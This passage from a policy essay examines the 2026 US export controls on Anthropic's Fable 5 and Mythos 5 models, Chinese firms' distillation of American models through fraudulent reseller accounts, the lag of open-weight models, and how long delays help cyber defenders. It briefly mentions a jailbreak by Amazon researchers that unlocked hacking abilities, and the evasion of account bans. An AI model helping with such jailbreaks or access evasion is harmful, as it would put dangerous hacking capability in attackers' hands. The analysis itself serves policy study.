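Anthropic's main objection was that the order withheld nothing new. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could repeat what Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers.

The result for Kimi matters most because an American order to Anthropic couldn't restrict access to a Chinese model. A foreign hacker could immediately have used Kimi instead of Fable 5 to repeat what Amazon's researchers had done.

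But the comparison is narrow. Known flaws are an easier test than undiscovered ones, partly because the known ones may have appeared in a model's training data. Anthropic also didn't test whether Kimi could match Mythos 5's strongest abilities, which the company says exceed those of every other model. If officials were right that the jailbreak gave users access to those abilities, Kimi's success with simple flaws doesn't address their concern. And Anthropic ran the comparison itself, when it badly wanted its product back on sale.

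### The terms of the return

Lutnick withdrew the controls after an evaluation of what he called "diversion risks". In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious use of its models, to search for security weaknesses and repair them, and to contribute to standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic also promised officials early access to its strongest models and their protections, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It added a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. It was unclear which of these changes had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

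The order gave Washington more influence over later releases. An official said that any future model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government first (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). On the day the department approved the list for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. It is much harder to tell whether the order also stopped an attack. Nobody has published evidence that it did, but a hacker who gave up for lack of a model would leave little trace.

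Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, called the policy erratic. He pointed out that the bureau that stopped Fable and Mythos was also permitting exports of high-end AI chips to China, in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. (Washington announced tighter chip rules in November.)

### Allies without access

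The order treated Britain and France the same as China. The European Commission responded that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

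Defenders lost access as well. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities suffered. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that even the US National Security Agency, which had been testing Mythos, had to stop. Foreign defenders waited longest. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still negotiating access for Project Glasswing's international partners.

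European politicians called for AI that no foreign government can switch off, but building it will take years. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, notes that the European Union's plan to triple its data-centre capacity runs over five to seven years, and that the models of Mistral, its leading developer, trail the American ones. Until then, customers who no longer trust that American models will stay available can turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might raise American leverage for a time but could push allies to depend less on American AI later. If he is right, each cutoff will make the next one less effective.

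### Copying a model through its answers

Hosted access keeps a model's weights at home but sends its answers abroad, where a competitor can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing this. It reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

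Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies accessed it through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. On average, each account in the three campaigns made fewer than 700 exchanges, a number that a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic identified the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill.

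Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If a provider takes a week to detect a distillation campaign, the customer may therefore already have a week's worth of answers from its latest model.

Banning accounts doesn't recover the answers their users have already collected. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used the examples to further train an Alibaba model, and could reuse them without going back to OpenAI.

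In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies also said Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models.

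The Chinese embassy in Washington had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Chinese officials responded more mildly at talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and American companies routinely distil their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competitors.

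Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The dates suggest some caution about crediting K3 to distillation of Fable 5 in particular. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5 came out, and the June order had kept Fable 5 offline for about half of that time. Moonshot could have gathered useful answers in the remaining 18 days or so, but would have had little time to train on them before the announcement.

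Distillation also copies mainly the skills that a provider lets users access. Fable 5's classifiers pass most hacking requests to a weaker model, so somebody training on its answers would collect many good examples of programming and far fewer of breaking into systems. The protections on a hosted model may therefore slow the spread of its most dangerous skills even when they can't prevent copying. They won't stop that spread entirely, because general programming ability is useful for hacking too.

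### How far behind open-weight models are

Moonshot said it would publish K3's weights on 27 July and has since done so. That made K3 the strongest open-weight model of the summer. In Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The 37 days between the two announcements therefore understate the gap.

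Epoch AI, a research group, found that in 2025 open-weight models took an average of around three months to match the best closed model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. For K3, the blogger thezvi estimates a lag of at least four months, and most likely six, in *On Kimi K3*. This is one person's overall judgement, but it allows for two problems with benchmarks. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in practical work, and Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort, which usually took far more computation than its competitors used in similar tests.

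Neither figure measures misuse. The Decoder reports that a British institute tested K3's hacking skills and found them far behind those of the leading models. So an open-weight model can be a few months behind at office work but much further behind at attacking networks. Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected companies in April, and when K3's weights came out more than three months later, no published model had matched Mythos's hacking abilities. This is better evidence for withholding than the June order, although the suspected Chinese access would weaken it if it happened.

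### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Toner argued that a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year, and used a tenfold annual fall as an example. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured part of the real decline. They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results from language models built between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to predict text to a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

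At that rate, the fall from $100 million to $100,000 in Toner's example would take about ten halvings, or between six and seven years instead of three, with a range of about four to nearly twelve years. These estimates include only better algorithms, so cheaper chips and distillation would shorten them. The rate is also based on predicting text, and the cost of a model that can hack a power grid may fall faster or more slowly.

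All of this assumes that everyone has to train their own model. Once any developer publishes the weights of a dangerous one, everyone else pays only to run it. K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, too much for a laptop but not for a few rented servers. The time a government gains by withholding a model therefore depends less on when a small group could afford to train an equivalent than on when the first well-funded company abroad publishes one.

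### Centrifuges take years

Uranium enrichment spreads far more slowly. Iran began work on centrifuges in the 1980s but announced only in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade. Pakistan was faster, but even with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the mid-1970s, it did not produce highly enriched uranium until the early 1980s.

Even with the centrifuge designs, Pakistan had to make thousands of precise machines, find the materials and get the cascades to run, and export controls could interfere with every step. Somebody who steals a model's weights needs only suitable computers, which they may already have. A six-month delay is a small setback to a centrifuge programme that takes ten years, but six months could be a closed AI model's entire lead. Nuclear suppliers could also hope that a government would change its mind, or fall,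 before it had a bomb, whereas half a year is too short to expect every possible hacker to give up.

### What defenders can do in six months

A few months is enough time to fix some widely used software, test a new model's protections and warn the organisations most at risk, but not to replace a hospital's old equipment or develop a vaccine. Who has the model during those months matters a great deal, as a hypothetical example shows.

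Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in the world's software, half of them in products that foreign companies maintain. Defenders repair 150 flaws a month with the model and 30 without it. After six months, a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model that any attacker can use.

| Who can use the model for the first six months | Flaws left when attackers get an equivalent |
|---|---|
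| Everyone, including attackers | 1,000, because attackers have it on the first day |
| Defenders everywhere | 100 |
| American defenders only | 460 |
| Nobody | 820 |

Withholding the model from everyone, as happened between 12 and 26 June, wastes most of the delay. Much of it is still wasted if only foreign defenders are denied access, and some of the 410 flaws left in foreign products would be on American computers. The table assumes that access makes repairs five times faster. If companies can't test and install patches any faster than before, the last three rows will differ little, and a delay will help little no matter who has the model.

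Recalling a model largely harms people who had no say in the decision. Foreign hospitals and businesses lose a tool they may have built their work around, while the supplier loses sales and some of its customers' trust. American users lost access as well in June, because nobody could separate them from foreign users. A limited release before the public gets a model, like that of Mythos in April, does less harm than a recall because few people depend on the model yet.

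### Measuring whether a delay is worth it

Testers could measure how long a dangerous skill such as hacking stays out of reach, which general benchmarks can't show. They could write new software with 50 hidden flaws that no model has read about, and test each leading closed and open-weight model on it when the model is released. They should also train the open-weight models further on hacking, as a serious attacker would. If the best closed model found 40 of the flaws in April and no open-weight model did so until the following February, withholding the closed model could have kept that level of skill out of reach for up to ten months. The testers would need new flaws each time, because developers might train on the old ones.

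That figure is an upper limit, since some of the people a government excludes will get access anyway. Testers could measure this by posing as barred customers and trying to buy access through resellers. If 40 of 50 succeeded within a week, the ban would mostly exclude people who don't try to evade it.

It would be harder to find out whether defenders use the time. Somebody would have to record how quickly organisations with early access repair flaws and how soon their customers install the patches, then compare them with similar organisations still waiting. The events of June 2026 provide little evidence, because at first nobody had access, and the approved American organisations then had Mythos 5 for only four days before the controls ended. In a planned release, if more foreign hospitals and utilities qualified for early access than the supplier could support, the supplier could choose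 the first group by lot. A clear difference in repair times between that group and the others would show how much the delay slows repairs for defenders who have to wait.
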